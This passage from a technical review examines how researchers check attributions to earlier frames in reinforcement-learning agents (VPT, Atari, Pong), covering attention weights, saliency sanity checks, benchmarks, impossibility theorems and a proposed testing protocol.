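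With 64 heads, many frames could stand out in the plot by chance. If each head put all its weight on one of the 128 frames at random, about 51 frames would appear at full strength. Random choices would not produce long diagonals, so the diagonals show that heads repeatedly attend to the same frames. Several heads could still produce a single diagonal, with one attending to a frame for a second before another takes over.

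The dark band for recent frames could likewise come from very few heads. Head 0.9 alone would darken the previous frame's position at nearly every step. Plotting how many heads in each layer exceed a given weight would show whether many heads attend to recent frames.

### Do highly weighted frames change the agent's actions?

Jucys and colleagues also showed the agent the first frame of an episode 1,000 times in a row, and head 1.2 still attended to every fourth frame. VPT had trained without frame skipping or a frame stack, so the pattern did not come from those. The agent's swinging arm repeats its motion every four frames, which might explain why a head would learn this pattern.

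This experiment also shows that differences in attention weight can have no effect on the decision. The plot shows clearly higher weights on some frames than on others, but if all the frames are the same, their values should be the same too, and the head's output does not depend on which of them gets the weight.

In another experiment, Jucys and colleagues replaced the frame at step 50 with an image of the open inventory and left the rest of the recording unchanged. Head 0.1 then put nearly all its weight on that frame for most of the time it remained in the window. This replay test could have compared the frame's weight with its effect on the agent's actions, but they report an effect size only for steps after the frame had left the window, when action probabilities differed by about 0.1 per cent. The effect while the head was attending to the frame would be more informative. An inventory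 screen that appears for a twentieth of a second is also unusual, so the head's response to it may not be typical.

A third experiment replaced 128 consecutive frames with plain red ones. Once the normal frames returned, the probability of attacking the tree in front of the agent recovered to nearly 100 per cent within a few frames. The agent could see the tree, so it may not have needed its memory to keep chopping. The probabilities for moving the camera, which the agent was less certain about, took much longer to recover. Red frames stayed in the agent's window for another 128 steps and could have disturbed its decisions directly, so the slower recovery does not show that it had lost useful information.

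Jucys and colleagues also reset the memory at every step, so that the agent saw only the current frame. It barely reached a tree and chopped one log, and it failed to craft anything. This shows that VPT relies heavily on its memory, but because the reset removed all past frames, it can't show whether the key frames mattered or only the last three or four. A better test would hide only the key frames, then hide the same number of other old frames for comparison.

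The study also includes gradient saliency maps. When the agent chops wood, the maps highlight the tree, and from a distance they highlight the leaves more than the trunk. They also highlight the crafting area of the inventory screen, even when the inventory is empty. The maps show which parts of the screen the agent is sensitive to, but not how far back in time that sensitivity extends. Calculating the same gradients for all 128 frames and comparing them with the attention weights would test whether the agent is sensitive to the key frames.

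### Removing the output of a head

Researchers can also ablate, or disable, part of the network instead of changing the frames. Joseph and colleagues (2023), whose work Jucys and colleagues summarise, replaced the output of each VPT head with its average. Ablating head 0.9 significantly changed the logits for attacking, but the agent could still complete its tasks.

Jucys and colleagues also ablated individual numbers in the attention heads' outputs. Each head outputs 128 numbers, so the network's 4 layers of 16 heads produce 8,192 in total. They set these to zero one at a time for every frame of a 15-second recording. VPT runs up to a villager in brown clothes standing under tree leaves, apparently mistakes him for a tree trunk, punches him for about three seconds, and then looks up to chop the logs above. In the example they show for the first layer, the numbers with the most impact belong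 to head 0.9, which fits the earlier result.

Removing a single number noticeably changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was uncertain. When the probability was near 0 or 100 per cent, removing even the most influential of the 8,192 numbers made no visible difference. Jucys and colleagues argue that this is not just a result of how probabilities depend on logits, because they found almost the same pattern with log probabilities.

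Log probabilities do not fully settle the matter, however. Suppose an ablation always lowers the logit of attacking by 1, relative to not attacking:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.004% | −0.006 points | −1.00 |
| 50% | 26.9% | −23.1 points | −0.62 |
| 99.99% | 99.97% | −0.02 points | −0.0002 |

The effect inside the network is the same in each row, but both measures nearly vanish when the agent is almost certain to attack. Log probability shows the effect only when attacking is unlikely. Jucys and colleagues did see some impact on log probabilities near the start of the recording, when the probability of attacking was close to zero. Measuring the change in the logits would show whether ablation really has little effect on confident decisions.

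The result also comes from removing one number at a time. The other 127 numbers in a head may carry much the same information, so removing one is a weaker intervention than removing the whole head. Neither ablation identifies which frames matter, because a head's output mixes all the frames it attends to. To test a single frame, a researcher could remove its term, aⱼ × vⱼ, from a head's output and leave the other terms unchanged.

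### Information from before the window

The small effects that lasted beyond 128 frames fit the way VPT works. Baker and colleagues trained it to use stored results from earlier parts of the same video, so frames up to 512 steps old can in principle affect its actions.

The inserted inventory screen shows that some older information gets through. Little seems to have survived in that case, since the change was 0.1 per cent, although a more important frame might leave a stronger trace. Because of the indirect route, the upper layers could also still hold traces of what came before the 128 red frames, so those frames may not have wiped the agent's memory completely.

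A plot of attention weights cannot directly show the influence of a frame that has left the window, because it has no row for that frame. Any remaining effect appears under the newer frames that carried its information forward. Even the agent's death in the game does not clear the memory, so its first decisions after reappearing elsewhere may still depend on frames from before it died.

### Attention in Atari agents

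Many attention maps for Atari agents show places on the screen, not past frames. The agent in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) divides its view into 27 by 20 cells. Four attention heads weight the cells, and an LSTM uses the results to choose an action. The image-processing part of the network also has a recurrent memory, so the content of a bright cell may come partly from earlier frames, and the map cannot show how much.

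The past also affects where the agent looks, because the queries come from the LSTM's state at the previous step. Mott and colleagues tested this on seven games by training another agent with fixed queries. The median score was 541.1% of human performance for the original design and 274.7% with fixed queries. Scores fell in six games and rose in Seaquest. This suggests that earlier frames often help by directing attention within the current frame, and attention weights on past frames would not show that influence.

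Mott and colleagues tested their attention maps by setting every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero and rescaling the rest. The agent's scores stayed broadly similar, so it did not depend much on cells with low weights. The test does not show that the remaining weights rank cells in the right order of importance. Applying the same cut-off to the frames in VPT's window would show whether VPT can do without frames that get little attention.

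They also pasted an extra fish into images from Seaquest at an unexpected time and place. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired, then came back and fired again when the fish did not disappear. So the agent was responding to the image and not just repeating a memorised routine. But the fish stayed on the screen, so the test provides little evidence about memory. Removing the fish after a few frames and checking whether the agent still fired at the spot would test memory more directly.

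Later researchers have found the maps harder to read. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) reports that some of this agent's maps looked random or did not line up with objects, even in games where it scored more than 10 per cent of the human level. The paper promotes a rival method that produces sharper maps, and notes that no standard measure of interpretability exists. Sharper maps are easier to read, but they do not necessarily show more accurately what the agent relies on.

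George (2021), in *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, addresses past frames more directly. He found that Mott and colleagues' design did not learn the long-term dependencies in Breakout and Pacman, and he turned to transformers that attend over time. One design compressed each image into a single list of numbers, so it could weight frames but not places within them. Another combined attention to places with a transformer memory. It played well, but George found that its attention maps did not explain its actions well enough. He then used a vision transformer, which divides each frame into patches. In one version, attention covers the patches of all the frames together, so each weight refers to a particular place at a particular time. George judged these maps to be better, but a map that makes sense to a viewer may still highlight patches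 that contribute little to the agent's decision.

### Newer transformer agents

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a transformer agent for a strategy game in which players search for each other's hidden general. Most of the agent's attention heads had no clear interpretation, and many seemed to change roles when the situation changed, such as at first contact with the enemy. One head, whose weights cover patches of the map rather than past frames, appeared to follow the likely position of the opposing general. The paper tests this interpretation much more thoroughly than Jucys and colleagues could test theirs, comparing the patch the head weighted most with the general's true position at every turn of 2,048 games, about 1.5 million turns. A similar count for VPT could check how often key frames coincide with events such as breaking a block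 or finishing a tool.

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, measured reliance on images without using attention weights. Their transformer learned to play 3D games by imitating people, and its input includes both past frames and its own past actions. To test whether it mainly repeats those actions, they swapped each frame in a recording, with probability 0.5, for one from a different scene of the same game. They left the actions unchanged and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Larger models, up to 1.2 billion parameters, generally responded more strongly to the swapped images, as did models trained on more data, except when the data were very limited.

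The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's action probabilities before and after frames are swapped, which grows when the original prediction is more confident. If swapping frames turns a 60–40 preference between two actions into 40–60, the divergence is 0.08. If it turns 95–5 into 5–95, the divergence is 2.65, although the preferred action switches in both cases. Growing confidence may partly explain why the score kept rising after models had begun to overfit their training data.

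The test also replaces both current and earlier frames, so it does not show how much the model relies on its memory. Keeping the current frame and replacing only earlier frames at chosen lags would measure that directly.

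## How can one check that an attribution to earlier frames is right?

For most trained agents, nobody knows the correct attribution, so researchers have to check attribution methods indirectly. The usual checks test different things, so a method can pass one and fail another.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the network's weights | The scores depend on what the network learned | Whether the scores are correct |
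| Remove frames in order of rank | Highly ranked frames affect the output more | Whether this holds for other replacements |
| Plant a cue in one frame | The method finds a frame that must matter | Whether it finds natural cues, such as motion |
| Change the state of the game | A person's reading of the map predicts what happens | Whether the map itself is correct |
| Compare with human gaze | The map looks sensible | Whether the agent relies on those pixels |

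Researchers developed most of these checks for maps of a single image. They also work for earlier frames, with some changes.

### Explanations that nobody tested

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 used saliency maps as evidence about an agent, making 46 such claims in total. All 46 treated the highlighted regions as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with a further experiment. In one of these, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside the route. The agent went past without eating it.

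Atrey and colleagues complain that some of the claims cannot be refuted, such as Zahavy and colleagues' remark that a Seaquest agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy. That criticism seems too harsh, because one could test the remark by replacing the diver with an enemy and checking whether the agent's action scores stay the same. To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow.

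Atrey and colleagues tested three such claims about agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar, a game in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. They made saliency maps using gradients, blurring, and masking of whole objects. To test the claims, they used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers edit the state of the game. After an edit, the game draws an ordinary image, whereas blurring or masking can produce images that never occur in play.

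The claim that the Breakout agent aims the ball at tunnels through the wall of bricks rested on a saliency map that highlighted a tunnel. If the claim were right, a tunnel in another place should be just as salient. But the tunnel became less salient when the researchers moved the bricks left and more salient when they moved them right. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together.

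In Amidar, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score, suggesting that the agent used it to guide its route. The researchers changed the display in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, showing random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. All four lowered the agent's reward to some degree, but the saliency of the score stayed close to normal. For maps made by object masking, the correlations between changes in reward and changes in saliency were only 0.04 to 0.27. The paper describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. After an agent died, the calculation set saliency to zero and held reward constant, so early deaths affected both measures.

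The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach. In recorded play, the blurring maps gave this some support, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, only one enemy still showed a significant effect, and it was weak (−0.13). With object masking, moving the enemies made almost no difference.

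### Are the maps wrong, or only the explanations?

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but do not explain it. Shi and colleagues call this conclusion contentious, for two reasons.

The first objection is that the method does not work for recurrent agents. Atrey and colleagues tested only agents without a recurrent memory, and they acknowledge that repeated changes would work badly on an agent that can remember earlier ones. A researcher can avoid that problem by restoring the saved recurrent state before each test. A harder problem is that no earlier frames lead up to an edited state. If the researcher moves the bricks at step 100, the agent's memory still holds their old positions, and its response may reflect the conflict. The researcher then has to make the edit earlier and let the game run on from there. Recurrent memory therefore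 makes the experiments harder to design, but that is no reason to trust an untested explanation of a recurrent agent.

Shi and colleagues also object that the method tests whether maps match human expectations, when attribution should find what the model relies on. This is a fair criticism of the Breakout test as a test of maps, because an agent might have learned to use tunnels only on the right, and a correct map would then change when the tunnel moved.

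The Amidar result could also occur with correct maps. Suppose an agent's preference for "up" over "down" is F = 2s − 100, where s is the displayed score. Changing s from 40 to 60 changes F from −20 to 20, which switches the action from "down" to "up", but the gradient is 2 in both cases. A gradient map should therefore look the same even though the agent acts differently.

But Atrey and colleagues wanted to test what people infer from maps, and most of those inferences are about things like tunnels and enemies. The objection therefore supports the maps but not the explanations people base on them. Some of Shi and colleagues' own interpretations also remain untested, such as their suggestion that an agent shifts its attention to earlier frames when they mask the newer ones.

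### Randomising the network

A method that gives the same map for a trained and an untrained network cannot explain what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to design two tests for image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, working down from the output layer, and compared the maps at each stage. They also ran a version of this test that randomised only one layer at a time. In the second, they trained another network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

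Gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop, which sends only positive gradients back through the network, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using the network.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Even with many layers randomised, the map still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed fairly similar. With the signs of the scores included, however, the correlation between rankings fell to zero almost immediately.

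Both methods multiply a pixel's gradient by its difference from the baseline. Suppose random weights give every pixel a gradient of either 1 or −1. If the pixels of one old frame differ from the baseline by 300 in total and those of another by 100, the frames' absolute attribution totals are also 300 and 100, whatever the network has learned. A ranking of frames by these totals could therefore come entirely from the images.

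Passing the randomisation test is only weak evidence that an attribution is right, partly because the result depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes custom tasks in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the answer. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the original test to an image classifier, and takes the low similarity between maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

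### A benchmark on Atari agents

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods that alter the input and measure the effect. The comparison used DQN agents for Ms. Pacman, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, with 1,000 game states for each.

Most methods passed the randomisation test. Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method was the exception. Its maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer, which most directly affects the choice of action. The method adds up the changes in every action's score. When Huber and colleagues measured only the chosen action's score, the maps depended much more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. Another method, LIME, scored badly on one of three similarity measures, probably because it divides the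 image into the same patches every time and their edges show up in every map.

They then tested whether the highlighted pixels affected the agent's output. They hid the whole input, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with those ranked highest in the map. If the ranking is good, the output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. They measured both the Q value of the original action and its advantage, which is roughly how much better that action is than the agent's usual play from the same state. They hid the pixels with either black or random values, and used random maps for comparison.

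The table gives the areas for the advantage, using SARFA, a method designed to isolate what is specific to the chosen action.

| Game | SARFA, black | Random map, black | SARFA, random values | Random map, random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

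SARFA beat the random map in every game when the test replaced pixels with black, but lost to it in every game when the test used random values. Some of the losses are small compared with the variation between states, especially in Space Invaders. When SARFA itself used noise perturbation instead of black, it did much better on the random-value test, but its results on the black test fell to about those of a random map. Huber and colleagues had also tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find ones that worked for both tests.

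The best method also depended on the output. SARFA did best overall for the advantage, while simple black patches and RISE, a method based on random masks, were better for the Q value. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the game's score display, although the other methods' maps regularly did. This makes sense if the display helps predict future reward but doesn't help choose between actions.

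The benchmark probably does not test individual frames. Huber and colleagues describe 84 pixels as about 1.2 per cent of the state, which is correct for the 7,056 positions in one frame but not for the 28,224 values in the four-frame stack, so each step seems to have uncovered the same positions in all four frames.

### From pixels to frames

One can test a ranking of frames by replacing the top-ranked frame, then the top two, and so on, and recording how F changes. A stack of four frames has only 24 possible orders, so one can compare the ranking with all of them. A random ranking will be the best of the 24 about 4 per cent of the time, so one needs to run the test on many decisions.

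The test should also replace removed frames with something different from what was used to calculate the attribution. Leave-one-out ranks first the frame whose removal changes F the most, so it is certain to do well at the first step of a test that removes frames in the same way. Huber and colleagues avoided testing by deletion for a similar reason.

The randomisation test can target memory alone. In an LSTM agent, one can randomise the weights that connect the previous recurrent state to the new one and leave the image filters and output layer unchanged. If the attribution scores of old frames barely change, those scores do not reflect what the agent learned to remember. In an agent that takes a stack of frames as input, one can shuffle only the first-layer weights applied to the oldest frame.

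Shuffling the trained memory weights is better than drawing small new ones. In an untrained LSTM with all its forget gates at 0.5, a cell keeps only 0.1 per cent of its content after 10 steps. Attribution would therefore fall steeply for older frames even though the agent had learned nothing, and any trained agent with a longer memory would look different. For the same reason, higher scores for newer frames mean little unless the researcher has compared the agent with an untrained copy.

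One can test an attribution method by planting a cue in a known frame, so that the right answer is known in advance. The paired games of POPGym Arcade also provide a known answer, but for whole versions of a game. One could flash a small square in one frame, red for "up" and blue for "down", and reward the agent for making that move exactly ten steps later. Control agents would see random colours. A good method should give the frame with the square a high score for agents trained with the real cue and a low score for the controls. This would extend Greydanus and colleagues' hint-pixel test to earlier frames.

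For such a test, the agent must have learned to use the cue, and it should be unable to move between the cue and the decision, so that it can't read the answer from its own position. The lag between the cue and the decision should vary between training runs, so that an attribution method can't succeed by always choosing the same frame. Even then, a method that finds a bright square may miss a cue that consists of movement over several frames.

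### Histories that could not have happened

If a ball's height in four successive frames is 34, 37, 40 and 43, changing the first number to 46 makes the ball jump down and then rise. The agent has probably never seen this, so its response may be weak evidence of how it uses ordinary frames. A blank or blurred frame has the same problem.

When a ball moves at constant speed, the first frame has no realistic replacement, because any two later frames determine where the ball was and any change would contradict them. One can instead replace all three older frames with those from a rally in which the ball arrived at the same place from another direction. This history is realistic, but the test then measures the combined effect of the three frames. A researcher often has to choose between isolating one frame and keeping the sequence plausible. This conflict doesn't arise for information that appears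 in only one frame, such as a planted cue.

Editing the state of the game produces a realistic new image, but the older frames still show the state before the edit, so the history can be inconsistent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) reach unusual states by letting a second policy steer the agent there with legal moves, so every state they show can occur in the game. The same approach could produce consistent histories for testing memory, if the agent's network processed every frame on the way.

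Frost and colleagues use these runs to show people how an agent behaves, partly because they doubt that saliency maps are informative over many steps. Shi and colleagues likewise point out that gradient and perturbation methods usually explain a single action. A frame that looks negligible in an attribution to a single decision can still matter over many steps. Suppose replacing an old frame changes the agent's action at only 1 per cent of steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one different action over 50 steps is 39 per cent, and one different action in Pong can lose the point.

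### Maps that look right to people

*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared the saliency maps of PPO agents with human gaze in six Atari games. The human players controlled the pace of the game, so they had time to look around. A network trained on their eye movements predicted where a person would look in images from the agents' play.

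The average correlation between the agents' maps and the human maps was 0.170 for untrained agents and 0.320 for trained ones. As an agent's score rose during training, its maps became more like the human ones, with an average correlation of 0.813 between score and similarity. This suggests that the maps reflect something relevant to good play.

Similarity to human gaze makes a map plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful to the agent. Even the untrained agents' maps resembled the human ones to some extent. A faithful map can also differ from human gaze. When Guo and colleagues trained a Breakout agent to value distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones, its map highlighted the number of lives left, which people rarely look at but the agent may have relied on. The maps also came from the blurring method that Huber and colleagues found to depend little on the output layer, so some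 of the similarity may reflect what the image filters detect rather than what determines the action.

Gaze is even less useful for checking attributions to earlier frames. Guo and colleagues note that people can keep an object in mind without looking at it. Eye tracking therefore cannot show whether a player who looked at the ball three frames ago is using what they saw.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

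*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves mathematical limits on attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions.

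The theorem concerns what one can infer from such a score about the network's behaviour near the real input. If the lamp from the curtain example is the only feature, with brightness b = 1 and a baseline of 0, then by completeness its score must be F(1) − F(0).

| F | Score | Effect on F of dimming the lamp slightly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × min(2b, 1) | 3 | none |
| 3b | 3 | falls |
| 9b − 6b² | 3 | rises |
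| 6b² − 6b | 0 | falls |

A score of 3 is compatible with any effect, and a score of zero does not mean the output is insensitive to the lamp. Bilodeau and colleagues show more generally that for any local behaviour and any score, a network can have both. So no test that uses only the score is guaranteed to distinguish two local behaviours better than random guessing.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the region of interest, and that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Both assumptions usually hold for neural networks. But the theorem covers every network in the class, and training may produce only some of them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. Integrated gradients and Shapley values came close to random guessing on almost all of them. Gradients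 and the other local methods they tried also came close to random guessing on images. The image tests used individual pixels, so they do not show how well scores for whole frames would do.

The theorem covers Shapley values and integrated gradients for frames, because Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to groups of features. Those scores still have meaning. In the lamp example, the score correctly gives the effect of replacing the lamp's frame with the baseline, but it would be a mistake to infer from it what a different change would do. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients for sufficiently small changes. It also does not apply to attention weights and Grad-CAM, because they are not complete, but this is no evidence that they are reliable.

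Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network many times. If each random replacement has a probability p of revealing that the output depends on a feature, n replacements will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1, 22 replacements are enough for a 90 per cent chance. A replay test with many different replacement frames follows this advice.

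*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof relies on the Rashomon property, which means roughly that different features can matter in equally good models. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the result probably applies to them. For example, one training run might produce a Pong agent that gets the ball's speed from the frame two steps back, while another produces one that uses the frame three steps back. A ranking of frames could then be correct for one agent but not for Pong agents in general. Guo and colleagues found that saliency maps from five training runs were very similar (average correlation 0.924), but those maps compared places in an image, not frames.

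### A worked protocol

Suppose we want to know whether a Pong agent that sees a stack of four frames uses the oldest one, from three steps back. The agent has no recurrent memory, so we can test each decision separately.

1. Define the question. Let F be the logit of "up" minus the logit of "down", and count the frame as used if replacing it changes the preferred action in at least 5 per cent of decisions. Set this threshold before looking at any results.
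2. Record 1,000 decisions made while the ball is approaching, from at least 200 rallies. Add some randomness to the game so that the agent cannot play the same rally every time.
3. Prepare three replacements for each older frame: a copy of the next newer frame, the same frame with the ball erased, and a frame from another rally.
4. Replace the oldest frame alone and record the change in F and in the preferred action. As a control, alter an equally large patch of empty background in the same frame.
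5. Replace every other combination of the three older frames, always keeping the newest. With the original, this makes 22 stacks per decision, or 22,000 in all.
6. Find pairs of decisions with nearly identical newest frames in which the ball arrived from different directions, and swap all three older frames. This checks the effect of a realistic history.
7. Run the same procedure on agents with known answers. One group should need a cue flashed three steps before the decision, and another should see the same flash with random colours.
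8. Repeat the test on at least five agents from separate training runs.
9. Let the agent play full games with the oldest frame always replaced, and compare the scores.

The two most informative comparisons replace the oldest frame, once with the other frames intact and once with the two middle frames already replaced.

| Oldest frame replaced, others intact | Oldest frame replaced, middle frames already gone | Interpretation |
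|---|---|---|
| Action changes | Action changes | The agent relies on the frame in ordinary play |
| No change | Action changes | The agent can use the frame, but the middle frames make it unnecessary |
| Action changes | No change | The agent uses the frame together with the middle frames |
| No change | No change | No sign that the agent uses the frame |

If editing the control patch changes the action as often as editing the ball does, the agent is probably reacting to the editing itself. This is also likely if single replacements have a large effect but swapping the whole history in step 6 has none. If the three replacements give different results, the answer should name the replacement, for example "the agent relies on the ball's position in this frame, compared with a frame that has no ball".

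A negative result also has a margin of error. If a replacement changes none of 1,000 independent decisions, it probably changes fewer than 0.3 per cent of decisions overall. Decisions from the same rally are not independent, so if the 1,000 come from 200 rallies, the limit could be as high as 1.5 per cent.
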